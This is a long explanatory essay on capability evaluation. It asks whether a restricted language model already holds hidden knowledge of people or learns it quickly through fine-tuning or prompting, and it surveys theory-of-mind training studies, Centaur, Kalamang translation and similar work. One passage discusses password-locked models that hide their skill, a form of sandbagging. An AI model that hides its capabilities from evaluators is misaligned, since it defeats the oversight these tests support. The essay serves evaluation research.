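Whether a model "already has" an ability also depends on how much effort goes into finding it. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in a strict sense it can already produce anything. Li and Liu propose a more practical standard called accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can produce with limited attempts, computation and changes to its original probabilities. They call training elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more frequent, and creation (teaching, in the terms used here) if it enlarges the set.

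Suppose a model answers an open question correctly once in 200 attempts. An evaluator who asks once will probably conclude that the ability is absent, while one who asks 500 times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. The first evaluator would then describe fine-tuning as teaching the ability, and the second, having seen a correct answer, would describe the same fine-tuning as eliciting it. Repeated attempts reveal nothing on a question with two options, because guessing succeeds half the time.

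Li and Liu also explain why a rare ability can seem to appear suddenly. One common type of training rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving far from its original probabilities. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*R*/β), where *R* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives a good answer 0.5% of the time and a bad one otherwise. If the good answer's reward is higher by 4β, its share rises to about 22%, and if it is higher by 7β, to about 85%. A test score could jump in the same way even though the model could already give the good answer.

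Some behaviours are much harder to reach because they need a series of unlikely steps. If a task takes six steps and the model gets each one right once in 20 attempts, it completes all six about once in 64 million attempts. Repeated sampling won't find a complete success, but a search that saves promising partial results might. Li and Liu place such cases on the boundary between elicitation and creation. Persuading someone over a long conversation may be one such case, if a single clumsy reply can undo the effect of earlier ones.

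They conclude that a better score after training can't show by itself whether the model gained a new ability. A claim about hidden knowledge should therefore include the model, the number of attempts, the scoring method and the amount of computation used.

### How much fast learning should change the evaluator's mind

The evaluator can use Bayes' rule to combine these considerations. They start with a prior, the probability they give to hidden knowledge before the test, and convert it to odds. They then multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is if the model has hidden knowledge than if it doesn't.

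In an invented example, the evaluator starts with a 20% probability that a restricted model has hidden knowledge about beliefs, perhaps because the developer filtered the data carefully but not perfectly. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have hidden knowledge and 800 wouldn't. Suppose 90% of the models with hidden knowledge learn the stories quickly, and 30% of the others do so for one of the other four reasons. Fast learning is then three times as likely in a model with hidden knowledge. It occurs in 180 models with hidden knowledge and 240 without, so seeing it raises the probability of hidden knowledge from 20% to 180 out of 420, or 43%, which is still a little less likely than not.

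Next, the evaluator gives the 420 fast learners a control task. Of the 240 without hidden knowledge, most are good at learning in general, so 208 are also fast on the control task and 32 are slow. Of the 180 with hidden knowledge, 144 are slow. A model with hidden knowledge is 18 times as likely as one without it to be fast on the stories and slow on the control task. The probability that a model with this pattern has hidden knowledge rises to 144 out of 176, or 82%.

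The remaining 18% are models that learned quickly because of a shortcut, informative examples or knowledge of other agents. A second control task of the same kind would remove few of them, since a model that was slow on the first would probably be slow on the second. Altered stories, bare answers and stories about animals or programs would be more useful.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the prior. If the evaluator had started at 2%, the same two results would raise the probability to only 27%.

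Nobody knows the real ratios. Kane and colleagues did not establish how often their method gives a false alarm or misses a hidden behaviour, and a handful of successful comparisons are too few to establish these rates. If five models without hidden knowledge all learn slowly, for example, as many as 45% of such models could still learn fast. At that rate, five slow results in a row would happen about 5% of the time.

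Hidden knowledge also doesn't always produce fast learning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports tests on two password-locked Mistral models known to have the tested skill. With five examples in the prompt, the models scored 58% and 51%. After fine-tuning of all their weights, they averaged only 28% and 18%, and results varied widely between runs.

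If fine-tuning often fails like this, both conclusions weaken. If only half of the 200 models with hidden knowledge learn the stories quickly, fast learning raises the probability of hidden knowledge from 20% to 29%. Slow learning lowers it to 15%, compared with about 3% under the original 90% assumption. An evaluator who sees slow learning should therefore try prompting and other methods before concluding that the knowledge is absent.

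### What a model contains and how soon it could gain a skill

Inferring what a model contains from how fast it learns, as in the calculation above, requires a prior and a guess at how often each of the other explanations applies. A learning test measures much more directly how soon the model could gain a skill. If a model reaches 90% after 20 stories, the evaluator knows, without needing a prior, that 20 stories like those are enough with that training procedure.

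Most of the rival explanations matter less for this second question. Suppose two restricted models each need 20 stories to learn false-belief reasoning, one because it has hidden knowledge about people and the other because it is a fast learner that knows a lot about chess. Someone could teach either model equally quickly, so a developer who plans to publish the weights has the same reason to worry about both.

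Shortcuts still matter, because a model that has only learned to pick the original place hasn't gained the skill. If the model needs stories with explanations to learn, the evaluator should report that, since someone with only bare answers might need many more examples.

The difference between the two models matters more when a developer wants to rely on what a system produces today. A model that already contains knowledge of people might use it in its next transport design, even if it fails every direct test of social skill. The chess model would first have to learn about people, and the developer may be able to control what it reads. Fast learning on the stories gives that developer a reason to investigate further, but the evaluator has to test the other four explanations before treating it as evidence of hidden knowledge.

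## How much training do models need to gain social and psychological skills?

Several teams have fine-tuned language models on social tasks and published the scores from before and after. They were trying to build better models or benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), not to measure hidden knowledge, but their results give a rough idea of how much training an ordinary model needs to learn these tasks. An evaluator could compare that with the amount a restricted model needs.

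### Nine hundred questions

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has seven billion weights. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, a program scored the response, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. A correct answer earned one point, and using the required layout earned a tenth of a point.

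The questions came from three benchmarks. Hi-ToM has stories built from templates, in which characters enter and leave rooms and move objects. FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, so some miss part of what the others say. ExploreToM has false-belief stories generated to be hard for models. Sarangi and Salam took 900 training questions from each and trained a separate model on each combination of the three.

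They also kept two kinds of question out of training. The first is from OpenToM, a separate benchmark of stories a language model wrote about moved objects. The second is the FANToM list questions, which use the same sort of conversations as the FANToM training questions, but the model has to list everyone who knows a certain fact. The table gives percentages of correct answers before and after training on one benchmark. The "before" scores come from the original model, prompted to reason step by step.

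| Training questions | New questions from the same benchmark | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 44.4 → 82.9 | 59.2 → 59.9 | 43.0 → 45.8 |
| FANToM | 27.0 → 91.5 | 59.2 → 59.9 | 43.0 → 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 57.5 → 85.1 | 59.2 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 43.2 |

Training on all three benchmarks together didn't help with the other tests either. The model trained this way scored 59.4% on OpenToM and 41.8% on the lists. With 600 OpenToM questions, sampling error could move a score by about four points, so none of these models clearly improved on OpenToM.

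A large gain like the one on FANToM can mean little. FANToM's false-belief questions have two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50%. The original model scored 27%, so it usually picked the wrong answer, and reversing every choice would have raised its score to 73%. Learning to do that takes very little information, and it wouldn't help a model list the people who know a fact.

Hi-ToM's questions range from simple beliefs (where does Anna think the apple is?) to beliefs nested four deep (where does Anna think Ben thinks Carl thinks Dora thinks it is?). The original model did worse as the nesting got deeper, scoring 65.8% on the simplest questions and 34.2% on the deepest. After training on questions up to three deep, it scored 73.3% on the simplest and 94.2% on the deepest, which it had not trained on. People find deeper nesting harder, so Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model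 had found a pattern in the templates that predicts the answer better in more complicated questions. A model trained only on the deepest questions fell to 35.0% on the simplest.

The researchers also plotted accuracy after each of ten passes through the training questions. Scores on the trained benchmarks kept rising, while scores on the others stayed flat or fell. The model made eight attempts at each question in every pass, so ten passes over 900 questions come to 72,000 scored attempts. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how much training the model received.

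### Small models and large ones

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on the same 3,200 questions about 900 stories in the style of Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. They trained one copy of each model by reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the correct answers.

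The table shows results for three model sizes on three tests. The four-deep questions are nested one level deeper than any in training, ToMi is a separate benchmark, and the last column uses ExploreToM stories rewritten as more natural narratives.

| Weights | Training | Four-deep questions | ToMi | Rewritten ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | none | 23.8 | 29.4 | 55.0 |
| | reinforcement | 85.8 | 54.3 | 72.6 |
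| | supervised | 88.2 | 77.8 | 69.9 |
| 3 billion | none | 27.5 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| | reinforcement | 88.2 | 80.2 | 78.1 |
| | supervised | 92.7 | 79.6 | 75.0 |
| 7 billion | none | 28.8 | 54.7 | 45.4 |
| | reinforcement | 82.8 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| | supervised | 94.0 | 80.9 | 78.0 |

After supervised training, a model with half a billion weights beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on all three tests. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 46.2%, 62.0% and 62.5%. The 3,200 training questions probably taught the small model how these stories work, since they are unlikely to have given it a better grasp of other minds than GPT-4o has.

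The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. During reinforcement learning, the model with 1.5 billion weights shortened its responses by 88.4%, while its Hi-ToM score nearly doubled, from 40.7% to 79.2%. Supervised training, which did not reward reasoning, often matched or beat reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve current benchmarks without simulating anyone's mental state step by step. Short responses don't prove this, because a model can do some of the work internally without writing it down. One of the two seven-billion-weight models also kept writing out who knew what. When the researchers gave its reasoning, with the conclusion removed, to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini did much better on the four-deep questions.

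Lu and colleagues' models improved on ToMi, which they hadn't trained on, while Sarangi and Salam's models made no progress on OpenToM. Much of this difference is probably due to the tests. ToMi and Hi-ToM both use templated stories about moved objects, so a pattern that works in one may work in the other. Lu and colleagues' larger training set may also have helped, but the two studies differ in both respects, so we can't tell from them which mattered more.

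### Conversations

*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) uses questions made from conversations between two copies of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Each copy played a character with a personality and a goal, and wrote a private thought before it spoke. Each question is about what a character believed, wanted, intended, felt or knew at some point in the conversation. The right answer is the thought the model wrote at that point, and the three wrong answers are the same character's thoughts from other points.

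Fine-tuning a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights on 7,000 such examples raised its accuracy from 50.3% to 74.6% on new conversations with scenarios from the same sources. On scenarios from sources that weren't in the training data, its accuracy rose from 44.8% to 67.9%. On SocialIQa, an older benchmark of everyday social common sense, it fell from 63.9% to 46.7%.

Shinoda and colleagues interpret the fall on SocialIQa as overfitting, meaning that the model adapted too closely to its training examples. The gain on unfamiliar scenarios doesn't rule this out, because Llama wrote those conversations in the same way as the training ones. The fine-tuned model may partly have learned how Llama words a character's thoughts. The fall may also be partly an effect of scoring. The original model could read the answer options before answering, but the fine-tuned model never saw them, and the researchers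 took whichever option it gave the highest probability as its answer.

### Seven hundred harder questions

In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried to make training questions that shortcuts can't solve. In an example from a related benchmark, a robot called Grimmo lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human. It stretches out its arms and spins slowly, and the story compares this to a dancer twirling. The model must choose whether Grimmo might be imitating a cloud, a planet, a dancer or a glowing mushroom spinning in the wind. Grimmo could have seen only the mushroom, but Alibaba's Qwen3-8B chose the dancer.

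Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 700 questions of the harder kind, which they call ToMBench-Hard. They rewarded one version only for correct answers, and the full version also for well-ordered, relevant and concise reasoning. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Before | Answers rewarded | Answers and reasoning rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench-Hard (held-out questions) | 39.8 | 50.4 | 62.8 |
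| ToMBench (the related benchmark) | 61.8 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| SimpleToM (using what a character knows to predict behaviour) | 61.8 | 94.3 | 96.8 |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 68.8 | 88.9 | 87.6 |
| Hi-ToM (nested beliefs) | 55.0 | 62.3 | 70.8 |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 59.2 | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| TactfulToM (white lies) | 46.6 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
| SocialIQA (social common sense) | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Average | 58.8 | 70.0 | 72.7 |

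This is the best evidence in these studies that a few hundred examples can improve social reasoning in general. The model improved on five of the six benchmarks unrelated to its training questions, although only slightly on white lies.

Little of that improvement can have come from the 700 answers. If each question has four options, the whole answer key contains at most 1,400 bits. Rewarding correct answers alone still raised the average by 11 points, so the model must have learned most of what it needed in earlier training. This looks like elicitation, as described in the previous section. The MotiveBench scores fit that reading, because the original model scored 79.3% without step-by-step reasoning and 68.8% with it. About half of the 20-point rise therefore recovered something the model could already do.

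The version that also rewarded reasoning learned from other models' judgments as well as the 700 questions. GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning went through the right stages, and another model, trained on about 20,000 comparisons that OpenAI's o3 had helped to grade, judged its content. Training with these judges could transfer some of their knowledge of people. The reasoning rewards helped a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, considerably. Its average rose from 58.2% to 63.3% with rewards for answers alone, and to 68.8% with all the rewards. Evaluators who report a number of training examples should therefore also report who or what graded the responses.

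### Ten million choices

In the largest experiment of this kind, Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) trained a model to predict what people do. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices, and rewrote every session as text. Many of the experiments were about gambling, memory or learning by trial and error. In one, participants chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

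Binz and colleagues left the weights of the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 unchanged and trained added weights equal to 0.15% of the original number. They went through the data once, because more passes led to overfitting, and computed the loss only on the participants' choices. They held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing.

The average loss on a held-out participant's choice fell from 0.84 to 0.63 bits (converted from natural-log units). Existing psychological models, each designed for a particular kind of experiment and fitted to the training participants, averaged 0.81 bits. Llama was therefore almost as good as these specialised models before training on any of the data, although its prompt included each participant's earlier choices.

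Centaur also improved on experiments that were not in its training data. On a familiar task retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships, its loss fell from 0.91 to 0.74 bits. On a task with three slot machines instead of two, it fell from 0.89 to 0.61. On logic problems, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data, it fell from 2.77 to 2.38. A version based on a Llama model with eight billion weights did well on experiments like those in training but generalised less reliably.

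One test examined whether Centaur's knowledge was specific to people or applied to agents in general. In four economic games, Centaur had to predict the moves of either a person or an artificial agent with matching statistics. It predicted people's moves correctly 64% of the time and the artificial agent's 35% of the time, and people showed the same pattern. This suggests that Centaur's predictions depended on something specific to humans. However, the researchers compared Centaur only with people on this test, so the results don't show whether Llama had this knowledge before it was fine-tuned into Centaur.

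Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur's basic limitation is in understanding instructions. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they changed multiple-choice questions from its training data to include the instruction "Please choose option A". A model that followed the instruction would choose A every time, whatever people chose in the original experiment. Ding explains that overfitting can go unnoticed when the training and test questions share the same shortcuts. Centaur's main test has this weakness because the held-out participants took part in the same experiments as the participants whose data it was trained on. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also concludes that judging a fine-tuned model on psychology experiments requires carefully examining its training data.

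Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person. Someone who has chosen the left slot machine eight times in a row will probably choose it again, and a model can predict this from the repetition alone. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Players have to work out the rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. A model designed for this test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur played the game, it made many more mistakes than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

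### What would show social competence?

All of these studies found fast gains, but they disagree on whether the models gained social skill or learned the format of the questions. The number of examples a model needs depends on the answer. Sarangi and Salam's model passed 90% on FANToM after training on 900 questions, so it needed at most 900 examples to reach that threshold. If the threshold is instead a clear improvement on OpenToM, 900 examples were not enough.

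A better test would ask new questions that someone who understands the story could also answer. For the story about David's wine, the evaluator could ask which guests know where the bottle is, what David will say if somebody asks for a glass, or whether Marta should speak to him before he goes to the garage. A model that has learned that David still believes what he last saw should do better on all of these, while one that has learned to pick the original place should improve only on the familiar question.

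The evaluator also needs altered stories, such as the one with the transparent bag of popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a study in which a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks so that models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But a model can still use the same shortcut on new stories if they have the same structure as the old ones.

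In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models' scores on false-belief stories also depended strongly on whether the question used a verb such as "thinks", which doesn't imply that the belief is true. A model could learn to answer with the original place when the question contains this verb. Asking both where David thinks the wine is and where he will look would help reveal this.

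Adding irrelevant details to questions is another useful check. Wu and colleagues took 40 questions that both their trained model and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 had answered correctly, and added details that fitted the story but didn't change the answer. Both models kept similar accuracy, but DeepSeek-R1 needed much longer reasoning.

A model can pass all these tests by answering questions about social situations, but manipulating someone also requires acting on the answers, often over a long conversation in which the other person reacts. None of these fine-tuning studies measured whether training made a model better at persuading or deceiving people. To measure that, an evaluator would need to let the model talk to real or simulated people and record what they believe or do afterwards.

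### Models that had already read about people

The original models in these studies had already trained on trillions of tokens, many of them written by people. Their developers had also trained most of them to follow instructions. The few hundred or few thousand examples came after this training, so the counts measure how quickly a model learns when it already knows a great deal about people, and they belong at the low end of any scale for restricted models.

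*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* gives some idea of how much a model's original training contributes. The researchers tested language models at different stages of this training. Accuracy on false-belief stories rose as training went on, and was highest in large models trained on a lot of text. In Olmo 2, an open model with 13 billion weights, accuracy on questions about the events of a story improved earlier than accuracy on false beliefs, and generally reached a higher level. A restricted model might therefore need to learn to track where characters are before it could learn what they believe.

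The counts from the fine-tuning studies are also rough. Each study reports its main results for a single training set size, so none gives the loss-data curve that an evaluator would need. The counts of 700, 900 and 3,200 are upper limits on the number of questions needed to reach the models' scores, and far fewer might have been enough.

### Networks that start with nothing

Networks that have never trained on human writing are at the far end of the scale. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, trained such networks on false-belief stories, starting from random weights. The only training text was 1.0 to 1.3 million computer-generated stories, which each network went through 20 times. Most of the experiments used networks with about 370 million weights.

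The stories used 12 names, 10 containers and four objects. The networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on simple questions about one person's belief, even for story structures that were not in training. Wang and Wang then asked nested questions, which the networks had never seen. On questions nested two deep with three containers to choose from, accuracy ranged from 55.8% to 78.7% depending on the complexity of the story, compared with 33% for guessing. They conclude that the networks had generalised from simple beliefs to beliefs about beliefs.

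The way the stories were generated gives a reason to doubt this. Each character moves the object somewhere and then leaves for good. For example, Oliver moves the apple to the box and leaves, and then Jack moves it to the basket and leaves. The network can correctly answer that Oliver thinks the apple is in the box by looking up where Oliver moved it, without using the idea that he missed Jack's move.

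The same lookup also answers most of the nested questions. If the question is where Oliver thinks Jack thinks the apple is, the correct answer depends on whether Oliver was still in the room when Jack left. If he was, the answer is where Jack put the apple. If he wasn't, as in this story, the answer is where Oliver put it. A network that ignored the second name and always gave the first person's container would be wrong only when the first person saw the second leave and their containers differ. In the smallest stories, with four characters, the first person saw the second leave in one third of the possible questions, and the containers differ in two thirds of those. The shortcut therefore gets 78% of questions right (1 − 1/3 × 2/3), and the network scored 78.7%.

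In the most complex stories, the shortcut got 80% right and the network got 55.8%. Networks with about a billion weights scored above 80%, but the shortcut scored between 70% and 84% across all the settings. Comparing the networks with guessing therefore makes them look much more capable than they are, and their scores are weak evidence that they learned anything about beliefs.

The ratio of the million stories here to the 3,200 questions that Lu and colleagues used is not a reliable measure of savings, because the tasks are different and neither team looked for the smallest number of examples that would work. Wang and Wang's networks also had to learn from these stories what every word meant.

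Other researchers have trained networks on behaviour instead of text. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes an experiment in which Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues simulated many agents with different goals and different abilities to see their surroundings. Networks with no prior concept of a mind learned to predict what the agents would do, and to some extent allowed for their false beliefs. A system can therefore learn something like belief tracking without human data, but these agents were simple programs, and predicting them is very different from predicting people.

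The 2021 paper also cites experiments in which standard networks struggled to represent false beliefs, and suggests that a network probably needs built-in assumptions about rational action. This is less convincing because language models' scores on false-belief stories have since risen with more training text.

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers trained a capable model without human content, then measured how many examples it needed to learn social skills, so nobody knows how slowly a model with no knowledge of people would learn them. If a restricted model needed 20,000 stories to learn false-belief reasoning, an evaluator could tell that it learned more slowly than the ordinary models, which needed at most a few thousand questions, but not how close it came to a model that knew nothing about people.

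## Do examples in the prompt measure the same thing as fine-tuning?

Instead of fine-tuning a model on 20 stories, an evaluator can put the stories and their answers in the prompt and then ask about a new one. This takes much less compute, and it is closer to what a deployed system would face, since users can usually write whatever they like in a prompt but can't retrain the model. However, the number of examples a model needs in the prompt can differ widely from the number it needs in fine-tuning.

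### Examples as evidence

One account of in-context learning treats it as updating on evidence. Training leaves a model with many hypotheses about how a text might continue, each with some probability. Examples in the prompt raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted them well.

Suppose a prompt contains stories in which someone moves an object among four containers, each followed by an answer. Under hypothesis *B*, the answer is always where the character believes the object is. Under a rival hypothesis, the answers follow no pattern, so each container has a probability of 1/4. Each answer that fits *B* is then four times as likely under *B* as under the rival, and it multiplies the odds in favour of *B* by four. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

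log₂(odds in favour of *B* after *n* examples) = *n* × *e* − *D*

Here *D* is the logarithm of the odds against *B* before any examples, and *e* is the average evidence per example. Both are in bits, and in this case *e* is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The odds are even when the two terms cancel, which happens after

*n* = *D* ÷ *e* examples

If the odds against *B* are 1,000 to 1, *D* is about 10 bits and the model needs 5 examples. If the odds are 1,000 times longer, at 1,000,000 to 1, *D* is about 20 bits and the number of examples only doubles, to 10.

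Small example counts therefore hide large differences between models. A developer might filter the training data so well that the model assigns the idea of false beliefs a thousandth of the probability its unfiltered twin does, yet the number of examples needed would rise only from 5 to 10. Few evaluators would be impressed by that increase, and someone trying to teach the model would hardly notice it.

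Learning of this kind also looks sudden. With *D* at 10 bits, the probability of *B* is about 6% after three examples, 50% after five and 94% after seven, so an evaluator who stopped at three would miss most of the change.

The count also depends on which examples the evaluator chooses. With two containers instead of four, each answer gives only 1 bit against the patternless rival, so the counts double to 10 and 20. Another possible rival is that the answer is always where the object really is. If the character watches the move, this rival and *B* predict the same answer, so the story can't distinguish them. If half the stories are like that, the average evidence is halved and the count also doubles. Evaluators who compare two models should give them the same examples.

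*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) found that evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, so it replaces the simple formula *n* × *e* with γ × *n*^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. If γ is 2 and α is 0.5, for example, a model needs 25 examples to overcome 10 bits and 100 to overcome 20. The thousandfold difference in the prior odds now quadruples the number of examples needed, rather than doubling it. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses the same formula for prompts that trace a path through an invented network, and attributes the slowdown to successive steps being related, so that each adds less new information.

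Bigelow and colleagues tested their version mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. The model had to learn from up to 128 examples to answer questions in a way it normally wouldn't. In one task, they shuffled the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" for sentences from financial news. The correlation between the formula's predictions for held-out conditions and the model's actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across five sets of yes-or-no questions. Pushing the model's internal activity towards the target behaviour reduced the number of examples needed, much as if the prior odds had changed.

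They had deliberately chosen tasks that a capable model could do almost perfectly once it knew what was wanted. The formula therefore describes a model that already has the right hypothesis and only has to give it more weight. A model that needs 20,000 stories probably had no such hypothesis and had to construct it from parts, which is teaching rather than elicitation. If it had already had the hypothesis, then at 2 bits per story the stories would amount to 40,000 bits, and the initial odds against the hypothesis would have been about 10^12,000 to 1. Even with the slower growth in the example above, they would have been about 10^85 to 1.

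*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) suggests that prior odds might come from complexity, with more complicated solutions starting out less likely. In the simplest version, each extra bit needed to describe a solution halves its prior probability, so a solution that takes 10 more bits starts out about 1,000 times less likely. Tracking beliefs may take far fewer extra bits to describe for a model that knows about people than for one that has never encountered an agent with incomplete information.

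### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a model can benefit from examples in its prompt. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a familiar task, then applies what it already knows. In task learning, it learns a new link between questions and answers from the examples.

Pan and colleagues tested three families of language models on 16 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They isolated recognition by giving the examples random labels, so a glowing review could be marked "negative". The examples still showed that the task was about sentiment, but not which answers were right. They isolated learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removing any description of the task, so the model had to work out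 from the examples that "1", say, meant positive.

With random labels, accuracy stayed well above chance but hardly changed with the number of examples or the size of the model. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With arbitrary labels, small models gained little from extra examples, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B, which has 66 billion weights, did as well as they did with ordinary, correct labels. Gains were smaller on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

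An evaluator could borrow both methods. If a restricted model answers new false-belief stories correctly after 20 examples with random answers, it must already have had the skill, since random answers couldn't have taught it. The examples only showed it what sort of question to expect. If it succeeds only when the answers are right, the correct answers helped, though perhaps only by indicating which familiar rule applies.

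Arbitrary labels don't answer that question either, because a model that learns that "1" marks a positive review probably already knew what a positive review was. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning may partly be an advanced form of recognition.

Later work supports the distinction. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked models during their original training and found that the two abilities compete, and that stronger competition went along with poorer in-context learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traced the two abilities to different attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of its text. Removing one group of heads destroyed the models' ability to recognise the task, while removing the other mainly made their answers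 less accurate.

### A language from a book

To test how much a model can learn from a prompt alone, researchers need a subject that is absent from its training data. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, is close to ideal. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues published *Machine Translation from One Book*, a benchmark in which a model gets a grammar of Kalamang in its prompt and has to translate sentences to and from English. The best models produced useful translations, although a person who had studied the same materials did better. Even leading models still can't translate Kalamang without such help, according to *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026).

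The models appeared to have learned a language by reading about its grammar. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* by splitting the grammar book into its translated examples and its explanations. They gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a reference translation.

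| In the prompt | Words, approximately | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's translated examples | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The translated examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but they worked about as well as the whole book in one translation direction and nearly as well in the other. Presenting them with word-by-word notes closed most of the remaining gap. Scores rose with the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations added nothing significant beyond the words they contained.

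Gemini had no knowledge of Kalamang, yet one prompt tripled its score in one translation direction. So a sharp improvement from a prompt is poor evidence of latent knowledge when the prompt contains the information needed for the test. Kalamang vocabulary resembles the 100 customs in the earlier example, because learning one word doesn't help much with the next. The model combined the vocabulary in the prompt with its existing knowledge of English and of how translation works.

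Aycock and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same 1,239 sentence pairs, and which worked better depended on the model. Fine-tuned Gemini scored 6 to 12 points lower than Gemini with the pairs in its prompt, perhaps because it had already had so much training in following instructions. A Llama model with eight billion weights did better with fine-tuning when translating into Kalamang, scoring 18.5, while its instruction-trained version scored 7.3 with the pairs in the prompt. Translating out of Kalamang, the two scored about the same, at 23.0 and 22.9. A translation model with only 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuned for an hour on a single graphics processor, scored 34.2 into Kalamang and 28.6 out of it. None of these models had any prior knowledge of Kalamang, so the differences must reflect how well each one learns from prompting and from fine-tuning.

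A model's ability to learn from a prompt also has limits unrelated to the subject. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) gave models the complete rules of invented languages and asked them to translate. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammars and sentences got longer, and the models often chose the wrong word or invented one. Developers can also train models to learn better from prompts. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) rewarded models for good translations made with a grammar and dictionary entries in the prompt, and the models became better at using such material for languages they had not seen. A model trained this way might also need fewer stories in a prompt, even if it knew no more about people.

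### Scraps of French

Kalamang was absent from the models' training, but traces of a subject may remain in the training text after developers try to remove it. OpenAI's researchers took non-English web pages out of GPT-2's training text. In their 2019 paper, they tested the model on French by giving it a prompt with pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate. From French to English it scored 11.5 on a 100-point scale, while the best systems trained without paired translations scored about 33.5. The researchers then searched the training text and found about 10 megabytes of French in roughly 40 gigabytes, or one part in 4,000, much of it in phrases quoted in English pages.

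The sentence pairs can't have taught GPT-2 much French vocabulary, because they were few and the test sentences were different. They mainly showed the model that it should translate. Without the search, an evaluator might have concluded that GPT-2 was remarkably good at learning languages and missed that French text had got through the filter. An evaluator could easily make the same mistake with a model that seems to learn about people from a handful of stories.

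### Teaching Python to a model from 1930

Models trained only on old text offer another way to study learning without prior knowledge. For *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, and a modern twin on web pages. They also trained smaller pairs. They then gave each model a few randomly chosen functions in Python, a programming language created decades after 1930, and 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test.

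The old-text models did far worse than their twins, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus. That may show some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, as Levine and colleagues suggest, but it is far from being able to program.

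Fine-tuning on far more examples also produced a model that was weak at programming. *talkie-1930-coder* is a version of the 13-billion-weight model fine-tuned on 100,000 records of an AI agent working through software problems. It fixed an average of 20 out of 446 real software faults, or 4.5%. That score can't be compared directly with the results from prompting, because the tests were different.

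The score alone doesn't show how much the old text limited the model, since a modern model of the same size might also do badly on such a hard test. But the model did fix some real faults, so the long fine-tuning probably taught it at least part of what it had missed.

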